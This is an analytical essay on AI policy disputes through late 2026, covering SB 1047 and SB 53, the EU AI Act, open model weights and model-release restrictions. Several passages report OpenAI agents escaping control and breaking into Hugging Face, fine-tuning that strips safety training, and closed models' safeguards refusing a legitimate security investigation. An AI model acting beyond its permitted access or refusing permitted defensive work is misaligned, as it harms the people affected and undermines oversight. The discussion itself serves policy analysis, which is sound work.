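In June 2026 the US government restricted access to leading models, as Ng had feared, but the first company it restricted was Anthropic, which had warned most loudly about AI's dangers. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Then on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The newsletter Interconnects reported that Amazon, Anthropic's partner, had alerted the White House to the risk.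 Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

If Anthropic had been using fear to win an advantage, the plan backfired. It lost its best products for 19 days, and the damage continued after the order ended. Fortune (2026) reported that customers, especially in Europe, now saw the danger of relying on American models for anything essential, and that more companies were considering open-source ones. Interconnects observed that the open-source community saw the episode as a win. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that other countries might turn to Chinese AI. Open-source developers, whom Ng had expected such restrictions to crush, were therefore the first to benefit commercially.

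The government gained even more. Hudson Institute lists OpenAI's acceptance of a government-supervised release of GPT-5.6 as one sign of the government's wider control over frontier models. A Lawfare analysis published in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the voluntary framework was a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secret criteria favor companies whose executives have access to the right officials, so the largest laboratories may yet benefit at the expense of newcomers. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argued that Anthropic could also gain if companies tired of improvised orders and supported the formal system Anthropic had long asked for.

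The restrictions were a response to concern that the models could help people attack computer systems, and fear of extinction does not seem to have been the main cause. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump said in September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. A government can therefore take control of AI releases without believing the argument that Ng blames for such controls. Concern about hacking alone might have led legislators to impose the same controls, even if they had never heard of existential risk.

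The episode did vindicate Ng's concern about power. In his June letter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, he pointed out that both Anthropic and the government had just shown they could restrict what others do with frontier models, and that businesses and countries were now looking for AI that nobody else could switch off. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argued similarly that Anthropic's motives for keeping some of Mythos's abilities to itself might be excellent, but a private company was still deciding who could use an important technology. That is a good reason to want public control over such decisions, even if Amodei is completely sincere.

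On November 18, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Amodei had signed the center's Statement on AI Risk in 2023. The new statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

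It is hard to see how this could be part of a campaign to raise Anthropic's value. Some of the people most worried about extinction attacked the company that talks about it most, at a very bad time for its investors. The signatories agreed with the skeptics that Anthropic's conduct does not match its words. But those who fear extinction concluded from this that the company is dangerous, while the skeptics took it as a sign that the risk is imaginary.

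### Whether the talk does harm

Ng told the Senate forum that some students were avoiding AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction, and that sensational worries could distract politicians from products already causing harm. LeCun told Axios in May 2026 that "a small proportion of high school students" were somewhat depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then wipe out humanity. Jordan also thinks such talk is very harmful to young people.

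They are probably right that it frightens some teenagers, but nobody has measured how many. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, found no research on how even the more common warnings about jobs affect high school students. He cites a Gallup poll in which 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier. The poll does not separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment, and young people can be angry about AI for other reasons. There is better evidence that the fear hurts people who work on the problem. Forlini mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several leading labs and at the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

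Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction more directly in three experiments, published in 2025, in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and they worried more about the immediate harms throughout. Politicians have less time than survey participants, so the result may not apply to a legislature. But Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act mentions loss of control in the same paragraph as disinformation, cyberattacks and accidents in critical industries, so at least one legislature has considered them together.

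Whether the warnings justify the distress they cause teenagers depends on how large the risk is. If Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is correct, the warnings are not worth even a little misery, but keeping quiet to spare teenagers' feelings would be indefensible if Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is correct. People on both sides could avoid telling a 15-year-old that she is certain to die before she is 30, since almost no one who has studied the subject believes that. LeCun and Ng cannot use the distress as an argument against the danger, because their conclusion that the warnings do more harm than good already assumes that the danger is tiny.

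## California's SB 1047 and the case for regulating applications instead of models

In 2024, California almost enacted the kind of law that Ng had warned the US Senate about. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. It would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models before anyone had used those models for a particular purpose. Ng, Li and LeCun campaigned against it, and Bengio, Hinton and Russell campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

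The skeptics preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, rather than the building or release of general models. They had other objections to SB 1047, but their objection to regulating models would apply to any law of its type. It also bears on Carlsmith's correction premise, because if AI does harm only in particular uses, the people who oversee those uses can correct it without anyone supervising the model itself.

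### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. A model that cost $90 million to train was exempt, however capable it was. In June 2024, no existing system met both conditions, according to a RAND Corporation researcher quoted in Pillay and Booth's *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024).

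Under the bill, before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year.

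Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

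These harms are far less severe than extinction. Wiener (2024) told a member of Congress in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that "Terminator" risks were not the bill's focus. But the provisions on unsupervised models and shutdown would have applied to the early stages of the catastrophe Carlsmith describes.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. A court could also award damages or order the developer to stop. To decide whether reasonable care had been taken, the court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer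 had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer had to explain in its protocol how its tests dealt with modifications others might make. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap modifications that are most common. This was probably a drafting mistake, but it supports Ng's complaint that developers found the bill confusing.

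Earlier versions were stricter. In July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described a bill that would have created a new state division and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In August, legislators dropped the perjury provision and gave the planned division's work to an existing agency and a nine-member board. They also removed penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent danger, according to *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," VentureBeat reported.

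### Ng's electric motor

Ng gave his main objection in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), where he compared an AI model to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot control what customers build. Lawmakers regulate the blender and the bomb, and Ng argued that it would make no sense to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. In his letter *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he wrote that "safety is a property of applications," not of models, and credited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the point.

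Ng had used the same analogy against size thresholds in 2023, when he told the Senate forum that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a laboratory that makes a bioweapon. He suggested making the rules stricter as an application's reach grows, so that a company whose chatbot has 100 million users would have more duties than a research project with 100 users.

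Ng is right about many harms. Whether a model's mistake about a drug dose kills someone depends on how a hospital uses the model, and a medical regulator can judge that much better than a board of AI experts in Sacramento. His motor analogy is weaker when the model supplies the part that is hard to get. Someone with a motor still needs explosives and considerable knowledge to make a guided bomb, but a model that finds an unknown flaw in a power company's software and writes the attack leaves the attacker little to do. Ammonium nitrate is a closer comparison. It is both a fertilizer and an explosive, so many governments restrict its sale as well as banning bombs.

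An AI agent can also act as soon as its developer runs it, unlike a motor, which does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, so its reach in Ng's sense was close to zero.

Ng's other argument was that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its model. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he observed that people can remove an open model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and can trick closed models into giving harmful answers. He was right, and a law that required a guarantee would have been impossible to obey, but the bill's final text required reasonable care. His observation is also a reason to look for dangerous abilities before release, since nobody knows how to contain them reliably afterward.

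### Li and LeCun against the text

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, published three weeks before the final vote, Li (2024) argued on more practical grounds that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict, damage open-source software and cripple academic research. She also thought its threshold was arbitrary and complained that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

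Her point about misuse does not match the bill's text. The bill required developers to take reasonable care against a short list of disasters, not to predict every use of their models, as Marcus also noted in *Dear Fei-Fei*. She was right that it did not cover deepfakes and bias, but Wiener listed nine other bills before the legislature that dealt with such problems.

Li also wrote that every covered model would need a "kill switch," and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could shut down. But developers only had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, so a copy on a student's own computer would have kept running. Pillay and Booth reported this exemption the day after her article appeared. Russell (2023), who supported the bill, had proposed something similar to what Li feared. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, he told the Senate in December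 2023 that systems crossing certain "red lines" should be withdrawn, and that every copy of an open-source system should therefore register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it.

Li acknowledged that universities' models were below the threshold, but she worried that better-funded ones would cross it. To do so, a university would have had to spend over $100 million on computing for one model. Even then, a public university such as Berkeley may have been exempt, because the duties applied to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature later agreed to pay for it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers train large models too, so the bill could have covered some noncommercial work,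 though probably not much.

Li's stronger argument was that the bill could hurt university researchers even though it placed no duty on them. They study models that companies train and give away, and if a company withheld a model for fear of lawsuits, they could not study it. The bill's text does not rule this out, because a developer cannot easily show reasonable care over copies it no longer controls. Bengio (2024), replying to Li in Fortune, accepted that compliance would not be "trivial" for open models much more advanced than those of the time. He thought this was appropriate, since nobody can take back a model after releasing it.

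LeCun objected that the bill would regulate research. In a July post reproduced by Fortune (2024), he endorsed Ng's argument and wrote that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI." *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes him warning that without open-source AI, there would be "no academic research on large models."

He was partly right. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before they began training it, even if they never intended to sell it. But the ban on unreasonable risk did not apply to using a model only for training or reasonable testing. Projects that spent less than $100 million training their own model, or less than $10 million fine-tuning a model the bill covered, had no duties. The bill would have regulated research at a handful of companies, such as LeCun's employer, Meta, but almost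 no other AI research. Nobody can check his prediction about open-source AI because the bill was vetoed.

### Why Bengio, Hinton and Russell wanted rules on models

In August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the "bare minimum." The professors wrote that it required no license or government permission and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded Creative Commons, which helps people share their work freely, so he is hard to portray as an opponent of openness.

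They were concerned that models could attack infrastructure, help develop weapons, and act without human direction. These abilities are not specific to any one product or industry. A medical regulator would check whether a diagnostic program gives accurate results, and a banking regulator would check whether a lending program is fair. Neither would have a reason to test whether the model underneath both programs could help someone make a new pathogen.

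Russell had made a similar point to the Senate. He wanted developers to prove before release that their systems would not do certain unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. Such behavior is unacceptable in any application, so it makes sense to test the model for it once instead of testing every product that uses the model.

This is a good argument for testing models, but it does not show that 10²⁶ operations and $100 million were the right thresholds. The letter also argued that if the risks were "really science fiction," companies should not mind being accountable for them. But audits and records cost money even if the danger is zero, so Ng could reasonably object to paying for protection against something he thinks will never happen.

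### One cyberattack under two systems

Suppose a model cost $200 million to train, and an attacker uses it to find a flaw in a power company's control software and write a program to exploit it. The resulting blackout causes $600 million in damage.

| When | With rules on applications only | With SB 1047 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The model's developer has no special duties | The developer secures the model, writes a safety protocol and prepares to shut the model down |
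| Before release | The developer may test for this ability if it wishes | The developer must test for it, add safeguards, and withhold the model if the risk is still unreasonable |
| During the attack | The power company defends itself as its regulator requires | The developer can also shut down any copy it controls |
| Within 72 hours of finding out | The developer may stay silent | The developer must tell the attorney general |
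| Afterward | Police look for the attacker, and the regulator examines the power company | The attorney general can also sue the developer if it failed to take reasonable care |

Neither system makes the developer pay automatically. If the developer tested the model properly, added sensible safeguards and followed its protocol, it could win in court even though the attack succeeded. Without SB 1047, the power company could still sue the developer under ordinary negligence law, but the court would have less to compare the developer's conduct with.

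The developer's responsibility would depend on the details. If the attacker downloaded an open copy and spent $50,000 removing its safeguards, the original developer could not shut that copy down, but it would have to show that it had considered such modifications before release. If another company had spent $40 million fine-tuning the model and used enough computing power to pass the threshold, that company would have its own duties as a developer. If the attack caused only $50 million in damage, it would not count as a critical harm, though the attorney general could still argue that the developer had ignored the risk of greater damage.

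A defender of application-level regulation could say that the power company is the right place to intervene, since it must also withstand attackers who don't use AI. Ng told the Senate forum that tools for finding flaws help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix the flaws they find. But he made an exception for a powerful attacker with better AI than its target, such as a foreign state attacking a regional bank. Many power companies would also have weaker AI than such an attacker.

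Ng could also call a general-purpose agent an application and regulate it according to its reach. That would cover the example, but an agent that can write any program has nearly as many uses as the model inside it, so the regulator would have to test for the same dangerous abilities as under SB 1047, but at a later stage.

### The veto and the report Li helped lead

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give people "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also said it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

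Newsom's second reason is close to Ng's position. His first reason supports wider regulation and identifies a real weakness in the bill. California could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would only have risen with inflation. If a model just passed both thresholds and the price of computing then halved twice, another developer could train an equally capable model for about $25 million and have no duties under the bill.

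Newsom wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve," and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted better evidence first, and chose Li to lead a group of researchers who would propose new guardrails (Fortune, 2024). Her startup, World Labs, had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill, so Wiener's supporters had reason to expect lenient recommendations.

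The report, which Li led with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, appeared in June 2025. It took no position on any bill, but warned that without safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. Li had called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary, but the report found computing power the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, though best combined with other measures.

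These recommendations cover the developers of general models as well as uses of AI, so Li's position was never quite the same as Ng's. She opposed one model-level law, but her later work contributed to another.

### SB 53 and the European Union's two levels

Senator Scott Wiener used the report to expand a new bill, SB 53, so that the largest companies would have to publish their safety plans (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). Russell supported the bill in a statement in a later Wiener press release, repeating the comparison with sandwich shops. Legislators then weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to an Assembly analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025). Winshell (2025),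 in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The European Union had already chosen to regulate both uses and models. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes strict rules on others it considers high-risk, such as those in hiring or law enforcement. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that may pose a "systemic risk." *Innovation Can’t Win*, an article in Ng's newsletter, reported critics' fears that the Act could stifle European companies' early research.

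| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act, rules for the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main safety duty | Test the model and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
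| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No, but regulators can order a model off the market |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

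The power company example shows why Europe regulates both applications and models. If the company installs AI to help keep the grid safe, the Act's rules on applications cover it as a high-risk use. Rules on applications do little to stop an attacker from using a general model to bring the grid down, because criminals won't comply with them. The rules on general models at least require the developer to look for that danger in advance.

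SB 53 would do less in the same case. The developer would have to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and could face a fine for not following it, but California sets no standard that the model must meet, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) found that New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

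### The first year of SB 53

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, and the law did not cover it. SB 53 mainly requires reports of incidents that involve death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the break-in injured nobody. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener called the omission a mistake.

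SB 1047 would probably have done better. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The definition also required that the incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the break-in did not. But the duties to secure the model and prepare for shutdown would have applied during development, when the agents escaped. Regulating development, which LeCun had complained about, would have been useful in this case.

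On September 18, 2026, Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety plans, an order that LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that the agencies had to make recommendations on mandatory outside checks, auditors working inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. These standards may never become law. Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and that a US Justice Department task force is targeting the state's existing AI laws.

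The skeptics' predictions about cost are still hard to judge. Developers have not published what SB 53 costs them, and the law requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have. It has not visibly slowed the largest companies, since METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in October 2026 as before the law took effect. Small companies and universities are exempt from its main duties, so its first year provides little evidence about the harm Li feared. California's emergency services office is due to publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, without naming the companies.

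## The release of open model weights as a safety policy

LeCun opposed SB 1047 partly because he thinks publishing AI models makes them safer. A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own computers and modify it. Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023 and offered the weights of Llama 2 to almost everyone that July. LeCun was the best-known scientific advocate of releasing weights.

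His argument is relevant to Carlsmith's correction premise. If many people can examine a model, they may notice faults its developer missed. But the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an open release gives up one of the main ways to correct a mistake.

### LeCun's case to the Senate

In September 2023, LeCun argued before the Senate Intelligence Committee that open release helps with both safety and access (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). Outside researchers can test an open model, find its weaknesses and work on them in public. He expected AI to become common infrastructure like the internet, much of which runs on open-source software such as Linux. He said at the hearing that open platforms had won on the internet because they were more secure and easier to adapt (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2023).

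He was also afraid of what a few companies could do if they owned AI. He said that in a decade or two, an AI assistant might handle everyone's dealings with the digital world and serve as the store of all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He doubted that any single company could represent all the world's languages and cultures, and thought people would have to build such a system together, as they built Wikipedia.

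As for criminals, LeCun repeated what he had told Griffiths before the Munk Debate, that good people with AI outnumber and outspend the bad ones.

The following month, LeCun, Ng and Pineau signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually had more than 1,800 signatories. They acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and called the belief that only tight control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst."

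LeCun told the senators that not every model should be open and that the law should not require openness. He also said that, for Llama 2, Meta removed toxic text from the training data, had a separate team spend thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, and paid outsiders to report flaws. For the first Llama, Meta had vetted everyone who asked for the weights, but somebody posted them online within about two weeks.

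Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, agreed that openness helps technology spread but doubted it was the best way to limit harm from the most powerful models. He preferred to let outsiders use such models through an interface the developer controls, so that researchers can experiment and the developer can still set rules. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, asked whether a company's own tests could ever reveal enough. He said no test of the first version of Facebook would have predicted its effects on mental health or Russia's use of it for propaganda.

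LeCun replied that social networks had developed countermeasures to such problems once they appeared. That argument is reasonable for Facebook but poor for Llama, because Meta can change Facebook for all its users overnight and cannot change a copy of Llama on somebody else's computer.

### Why a model is not like Linux

When someone finds a bug in Linux, a programmer can locate the faulty lines, correct them and publish a new version. People install it because the bug puts them at risk.

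A flaw in a neural network is harder to repair than a bug in ordinary software. A tester may find a question that produces a dangerous answer, but the cause is spread across billions of weights, so there is no faulty line to correct. Developers usually respond with more training, which may fix the answer to that question but not to a similar one. Even a perfect repair would help only if people installed it, and someone who wanted instructions for making poison would keep using the old model.

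Anyone with a copy of an open model can also remove its safety training by training it further, as Ng himself pointed out when he argued against SB 1047. People can trick closed models too, but the developer can watch for this, ban the user and change the model for everyone.

LeCun's comparison with open-source software works better for research. Gurnee and Tegmark could look for a map of the world inside Llama 2 only because Meta had released the weights. Studies like theirs may help developers build safer models, but they don't change the copies people already have.

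### Harm compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm they add beyond what people can already do with closed models and existing tools. Few technologies are free of risk, so showing that someone could misuse an open model is not enough. For example, a chatbot that repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus adds very little risk. Its 25 authors included Pineau, who was then at Meta, and Narayanan, whose point about regulating applications Ng had borrowed.

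The table shows how they applied their six-step test in early 2024 to one misuse, the automated search for software flaws.

| Step | Answer for software flaws in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws to exploit |
| Risk without open models | Already considerable, since attackers have long had automated tools and need only one flaw |
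| Existing defenses | Several layers of protection, defenders' own searches and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model, and developers of closed models cannot reliably tell attackers from defenders |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in them, and better models do not greatly favor attackers |

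Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, though not for every kind of misuse. People had already used open image models, which ran on ordinary laptops and phones, to make huge numbers of fake sexual pictures of real people. The added risk there was considerable, and good defenses were hard to find. LeCun had told the senators that three years of open language models had produced no such harm, which may have been true of language models but was not true of open models in general.

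The test is useful because it requires people to state what they are comparing. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. But they acknowledged that their test does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside AI takeover as speculative, so a low result is weak evidence against the catastrophe Carlsmith describes.

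Comparing a new model only with those already available can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose a model needs a score of 100 on some test before it can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the best open model scores 60. If each new release scores 4 points more than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but the tenth release will reach 100. A developer therefore needs to check a new model against a fixed limit as well as against its rivals.

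### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI made both comparisons before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They trained one copy of the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and another at hacking. Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it noticeably less capable.

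The modified models still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could browse the web. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

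OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers agreed the model had not reached the High level. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not given rival models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

This was a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, because a serious attacker would not use the released version. The same reasoning that supported releasing gpt-oss would have counted against releasing the weights of the model behind ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that OpenAI was already treating as High for biology.

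Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. This seems to have had little effect, since o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced, did no better on the biology tests.

Stricter filtering looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing dangerous biology from the training text can give an open model a safeguard that withstands later tampering. Restoring the missing knowledge requires teaching it to the model, which is harder than undoing its training to refuse. But a filtered model may still be able to use dangerous information it finds through a search engine. Filtering is also less suitable for preventing hacking, because a model that is good at repairing software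 has to understand how software fails.

### How far behind the open models are

The strongest models have consistently been closed. The time open models take to catch up gives defenders a chance to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools without safeguards.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of three months. Its May 2026 estimate was four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results may be a better guide to the real gap.

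In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open model in the study was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.

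The difference in ability between two models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the best model could. At the faster pace of late 2026, a model with the same lag could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

The most detailed comparison, a July test of the Chinese company Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, supports this. CAISI (2026) reported that the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 hacking tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

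Still, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of success, 20 attempts would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks have staff and alarms, which the simulation lacked, so an attacker might not get 20 attempts. But attempts are becoming cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

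### The open model that helped Hugging Face

The best evidence for LeCun's claim about defenders comes from the same break-in that embarrassed OpenAI. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. The company first sent the material to leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

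Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no passwords or other sensitive data left the company. When it published this account, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. Five days later, Willison notes, OpenAI identified the attacking agents as its own.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) saw this as a clear example of why open models make defense easier. A closed model had attacked, other closed models had refused to help, and an open one had helped "save the day." He compared AI to a hammer, whose safety depends more on how people use it than on how the manufacturer makes it.

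He was right about what happened, and it is a serious problem for companies that present their safeguards as protection for everyone. But the developers of closed models could fix it without releasing any weights, by giving trusted security teams access to less restricted versions. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said the episode was no argument against safeguards on closed ones. It advised having a capable model ready to run on one's own computers. The incident therefore shows that open models are useful in an emergency, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

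### Meta closes its models and reopens them

By then, Meta had already retreated from the policy LeCun had defended. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might release less openly. LeCun announced his departure that November. The following April, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model after an expensive reorganization, without releasing the weights. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's open strategy.

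Meta partly reversed course again on August 10, 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model trained on Muse Spark's outputs. Patience (2026) reported in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta had also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and set up an independent board to oversee releases. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" and not reserved for a select few, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

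Safety was probably not the only reason for these changes. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness helped it stand out and gave it a political argument. Patience saw the release mainly as a way for Meta to get its AI onto other companies' devices.

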